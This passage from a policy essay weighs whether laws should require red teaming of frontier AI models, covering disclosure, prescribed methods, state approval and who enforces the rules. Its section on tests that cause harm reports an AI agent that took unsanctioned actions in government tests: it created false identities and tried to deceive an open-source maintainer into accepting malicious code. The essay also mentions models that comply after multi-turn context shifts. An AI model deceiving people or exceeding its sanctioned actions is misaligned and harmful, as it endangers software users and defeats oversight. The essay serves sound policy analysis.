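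The argument is stronger in the United States, where a statute could bind both the developers and later administrations. Elsewhere, it is a better argument for disclosure than for government testing. A red team report with the dangerous details removed is much less sensitive than a copy of the model, so a foreign government would have less reason to block its disclosure.

### What developers have put in writing

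Stelling and colleagues, working at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion could range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and two further researchers reviewed all the scores. Overall results ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

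Some of the worst scores were for open-ended red teaming, which means searching a model for kinds of risk that nobody has listed in advance. For full marks, a company had to commit to such a search before release, by its own staff and by outsiders, and explain why the testers had enough time, access and expertise. The results were:

| Company | Score for open-ended red teaming |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 10% |
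| G42, NVIDIA | 7% each |
| Anthropic, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | 0% each |

Even the scores above zero were for hints. NVIDIA, for example, said it might test for "emerging risks". (The search by a company's own staff counts for 70% of the score, so 10% for that part and nothing for outsiders comes to 7%.)

A zero doesn't mean that a company does no red teaming. On another criterion, whether companies' tests for known dangers match the effort of likely attackers, OpenAI scored 90%, and Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 75%. A more direct measure of design review is whether companies let outsiders vet their plans for capability tests. No company scored above 25% on that, and six scored zero. Companies can also weaken their commitments. xAI's February 2025 framework promised external red teaming of its safeguards, but the August version said only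 that xAI "may" show outside red teams unredacted versions of its publications.

Companies may do more than they write down. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so Anthropic got no credit for open-ended red teaming it had described in 2022. The study has other limits too. It checked whether commitments existed but not how good they were, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third overall. But if companies' practices are better than their frameworks, outsiders can't confirm it without seeing the designs, which is a reason to require disclosure.

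SaferAI does not appear to have published a newer edition, and its scores predate the policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026. The closest thing to an update is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which uses a different method and evidence up to 3 June. It describes fuller frameworks with "weak teeth", some of them without numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to decide. None of the nine companies scored above a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The grades cover governance and conduct as well as testing, so they do not measure red teaming alone.

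### Too loosely defined to require

Feffer and colleagues made the most thorough case for this objection in their 2024 survey of six industry exercises and 104 research papers. The exercises differed in their aims, testers and resources, and had no standard for reporting. About two thirds of the papers studied only harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 studied only harms that everyone would want to prevent, such as leaks of private data. All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues warned that red teaming could become "an approval-stamping process" in which a company says it has red teamed a model but not what it found or fixed.

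Spelda and Stritecky go further, arguing that red teaming can't guarantee safety because no amount of testing can cover everything a general model might be asked. In their view, its main effect is to make companies' claims of safety acceptable, and a mandate would make matters worse by adding the state's approval to those claims. Majumdar and colleagues likewise fear that red teaming will be a "performative exercise" if nobody acts on the findings, and complain that most red teams attack the model and neglect the product and people around it.

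Feffer and colleagues nonetheless wanted more guidance and requirements, because practice varied so much. In all six cases, red teaming had found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Even companies with experience of red teaming asked NIST for concrete guidance. Spelda and Stritecky's point doesn't rule out a mandate, because the law can require a safeguard that doesn't guarantee safety, such as a smoke alarm. The danger they describe comes from treating a completed exercise as proof of safety. Financial regulators avoid this by certifying only that a bank's test followed the rules.

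Standards bodies have made some progress since 2024. In November 2025, ISO/IEC published *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, an overview of testing. Part 7, which began in April 2025, will cover red teaming, including definitions and methods for planning and carrying out an assessment. DIN, the German standards body, still listed it as unfinished in August 2026. A working group has drafted Part 8, on assessing systems that generate text. Singapore proposed that standard, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*.

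The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 already requires security testing before release and encourages the use of independent testers, according to *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* by HackerOne, which sells such testing. But a standard doesn't bind a company until a law or contract refers to it.

By late 2026, a legislature could find a workable definition of red teaming, but it would have more trouble finding an agreed method for testing the worst risks. The ISO/IEC red teaming document aims to be "technology-agnostic", so it is unlikely to specify how to test whether a chatbot helps a biology graduate make a pathogen. The lack of an agreed method still counts against a duty simply to red team, which almost any exercise would satisfy, and against fixing one method in a statute. It hardly counts against requiring developers to disclose how they designed their exercises, because outsiders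 need to see the designs when exercises vary.

### Doing exactly the minimum

If a rule demands 40 hours of expert testing, a company that used to spend 150 may cut back to 40. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment on California's law, put the general worry well: governments that act early may entrench ineffective rules, while those that wait leave people exposed to serious risks. They favour letting developers design their own practices and having the state verify the results. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.)

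A minimum can still be worth having even if some companies cut back to it. Suppose four companies spend 150 hours each on testing and six spend five, and under the rule they all spend 40. Total testing falls from 630 hours to 400. But an attacker who wants a pathogen protocol can choose whichever capable chatbot is easiest to fool, so the weakest one matters most, and its testing has gone up eightfold. This would be a bad trade if the four careful companies also had by far the most dangerous models.

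A regulator can make minimum compliance less of a problem by approving each testing plan individually. Under EU financial rules, the simulated attacks in a bank's red-team test must last at least 12 weeks, but the bank can't meet this requirement by attacking something trivial, because officials have to accept the scope and scenarios. Minimum compliance is therefore a stronger objection to mandating a fixed method than to requiring approval from officials who can ask for more.

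### Methods that age

Anthropic argued in a paper published on 13 November that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may refuse a request at first but comply after the user changes the context over several messages. A law that had required such tests in 2024 would now have developers measuring the wrong thing. For some threats, no method exists yet. *AI Integrity* (2026), a proposal for government-led red team exercises, says it is unclear how to red team attacks that poison a model's training data.

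The usual answer is to keep the method out of the statute. The EU's law refers to the state of the art, and South Korea's lets a minister issue detailed instructions. That works if officials keep the instructions up to date, but NIST's unfinished draft suggests they may not. *AI Integrity* proposes starting with a pilot to find practical problems and build trust with developers. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts or those the government treats as critical infrastructure.

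Records also go out of date more slowly than techniques, even when software carries out most of the attacks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) predicts that automated tools will do most of the work, with human experts handling the hardest cases, and recommends that those tools produce records linking each finding to its fix. A duty to disclose could rely on such records without naming any tool.

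### Delay and conflicting rules

Donald Trump called Biden's reporting requirement a burden on innovation, although it didn't delay any releases. The objection is much stronger against requiring approval before release. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling roughly every five months. At that pace, it would grow by about 15% in 30 days and 32% in 60, so a company would lose a noticeable part of its lead by waiting that long if a foreign rival didn't wait. Its customers would also have to wait, including those who would have used the model to fix their software.

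A deadline for review would limit the delay, and the American AI Security Act would let a developer release its model if the NSA missed the deadline. If all competitors had to wait equally, none would lose its place to another. Approving a developer's testing programme once a year, instead of each release, would cause even less delay. But a developer could still lose ground to a competitor whose government requires no review, so delay remains a serious objection to requiring approval before each release. Requiring disclosure or a set testing method would add little delay beyond the testing itself.

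National rules could also conflict. An article from CEPA, a think tank, warns of overlapping tests and confusing standards as more governments set up institutes, and notes that Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis favour an American-led effort on standards. The article's author holds a fellowship supported by Google, but the problem is real. Its severity depends on what each country requires. If governments only require a description of a developer's red teaming, the developer can submit the same honest description in California, Brussels and Seoul with small changes. Rules that prescribe testing methods are harder to combine, although a company can often satisfy several by following the strictest. If governments must approve the red-teaming plan, two could demand incompatible changes to it, or one could insist on a classified test that the developer can't discuss with the other.

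### Tests that cause harm

To test for dangerous abilities, testers need access to dangerous systems. During AISI's July tests, which resulted in 19 unsanctioned actions, an agent based on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. eWeek reports that the agent researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no actual harm. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full abilities. In August, Meta disclosed that a mistake during testing by the security firm Irregular had let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit an outside service.

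If a mandate led to 1,000 more runs like AISI's, about 80 would include at least one unsanctioned action. Supporters can reply that developers already run such tests, and that if testers did not find dangerous behaviour first, ordinary users would find it later. This reply is persuasive when tests are run carefully, but a duty to red team with no further requirements could push inexperienced companies into running risky tests badly. That risk is a reason for the state to approve containment plans, even if it approves nothing else.

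### Which arguments bear on which law

| What the law requires | Best arguments for it | Best arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Some developers decline voluntary tests | Almost any exercise complies; extra tests bring extra hazards |
| Disclosure of the design | Published commitments are thin; results mean little without the design | A poor exercise stays legal |
| A set method | Careful companies would no longer pay more than their rivals | Companies do the minimum; methods age; national rules differ |
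| State approval of the plan | Officials can reject weak or unsafe tests in advance | Delay; conflicting instructions; too few reviewers |

Mandatory disclosure has the strongest case because the objections to it are the weakest. But a disclosure rule alone would still allow a company to limit its red teaming to one afternoon with five generalists, as long as it reported this.

### Candour and power

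A separate question is whether an institute that advises developers should also be able to punish them. OpenAI and Anthropic now show AISI unfinished safeguards. If AISI could fine them, their lawyers would probably review everything first, and engineers might stop mentioning tentative concerns. Such concerns are the hardest information to demand by law, because officials can't ask about concerns they don't know exist.

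But companies can ignore an adviser without power. A CEPA article praises AISI's work and concedes that AISI cannot impose decisions on anyone. The article also says that before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI fixed all the vulnerabilities AISI had found in it. This is good evidence that companies listen when they can fix a problem before launch, but it doesn't show whether they would follow advice to cancel a launch. Feffer and colleagues saw a similar problem in red teams. Because of conflicts of interest, internal teams may never recommend blocking a release, while outside teams that might recommend it often lack the power to enforce it.

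What the law punishes may matter more than who enforces it. A fine for having a weakness gives a company a reason not to look for one. If the fine is for hiding a weakness or running a poor test, as in the bank tests, the company is safer showing the problem to an official. Legal power can also bring out information that companies don't offer voluntarily, which is why the EU's AI Office followed up with formal questions after OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents.

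### Three ways to divide the work

Governments could let the institute enforce the law itself, roughly as the AI Office does. The people who understand a test could then act quickly on its results, without having to persuade another agency. But this arrangement would be the most likely to make developers less candid with the institute. It would also let one body both write a standard and judge whether it worked, and the Federation of American Scientists criticises the NSA director's role on the same grounds.

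South Korea is closer to a system in which an institute develops methods and a regulator enforces them. Developers can talk to scientists who have no power to fine them, and the regulator gets a method it could not have written itself. The difficulty is deciding what the scientists may tell the regulator. Companies will treat them as inspectors if they report everything, but if they report nothing, the regulator may approve a product that government scientists know is dangerous. A sensible rule would have them report imminent danger and deliberate deception, and keep ordinary weaknesses confidential while the company fixes them. The regulator would still need a few people who understand red teaming well enough to apply the method.

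Alternatively, the state could accredit private auditors. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October that comes close to this. It would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The framework behind the bill covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would also require Commerce to persuade a judge of an imminent, large-scale danger before halting a model, and would bar every other agency from suspending one.

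This would spare the government from hiring most of the reviewers, and developers might speak more freely to a private firm bound by confidentiality. But a weak red team exercise would not by itself be grounds for halting a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, under which licensed reviewers would judge whether a company's risk management was adequate. Anthropic would also be one of the companies choosing and paying the evaluators.

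The best arrangement depends on what the law requires. If it requires disclosure, accredited auditors could check that the disclosure is true, since this takes access to records more than state authority. If it prescribes a method, the Korean division of roles fits better, because scientists can revise the method while the regulator handles disputes. If it requires approval of each plan, the decision needs a public body with the power to reject plans and enough experience with models to know when to do so. The most practical choice is then an institute with enforcement powers, or a regulator with the institute's staff on loan.
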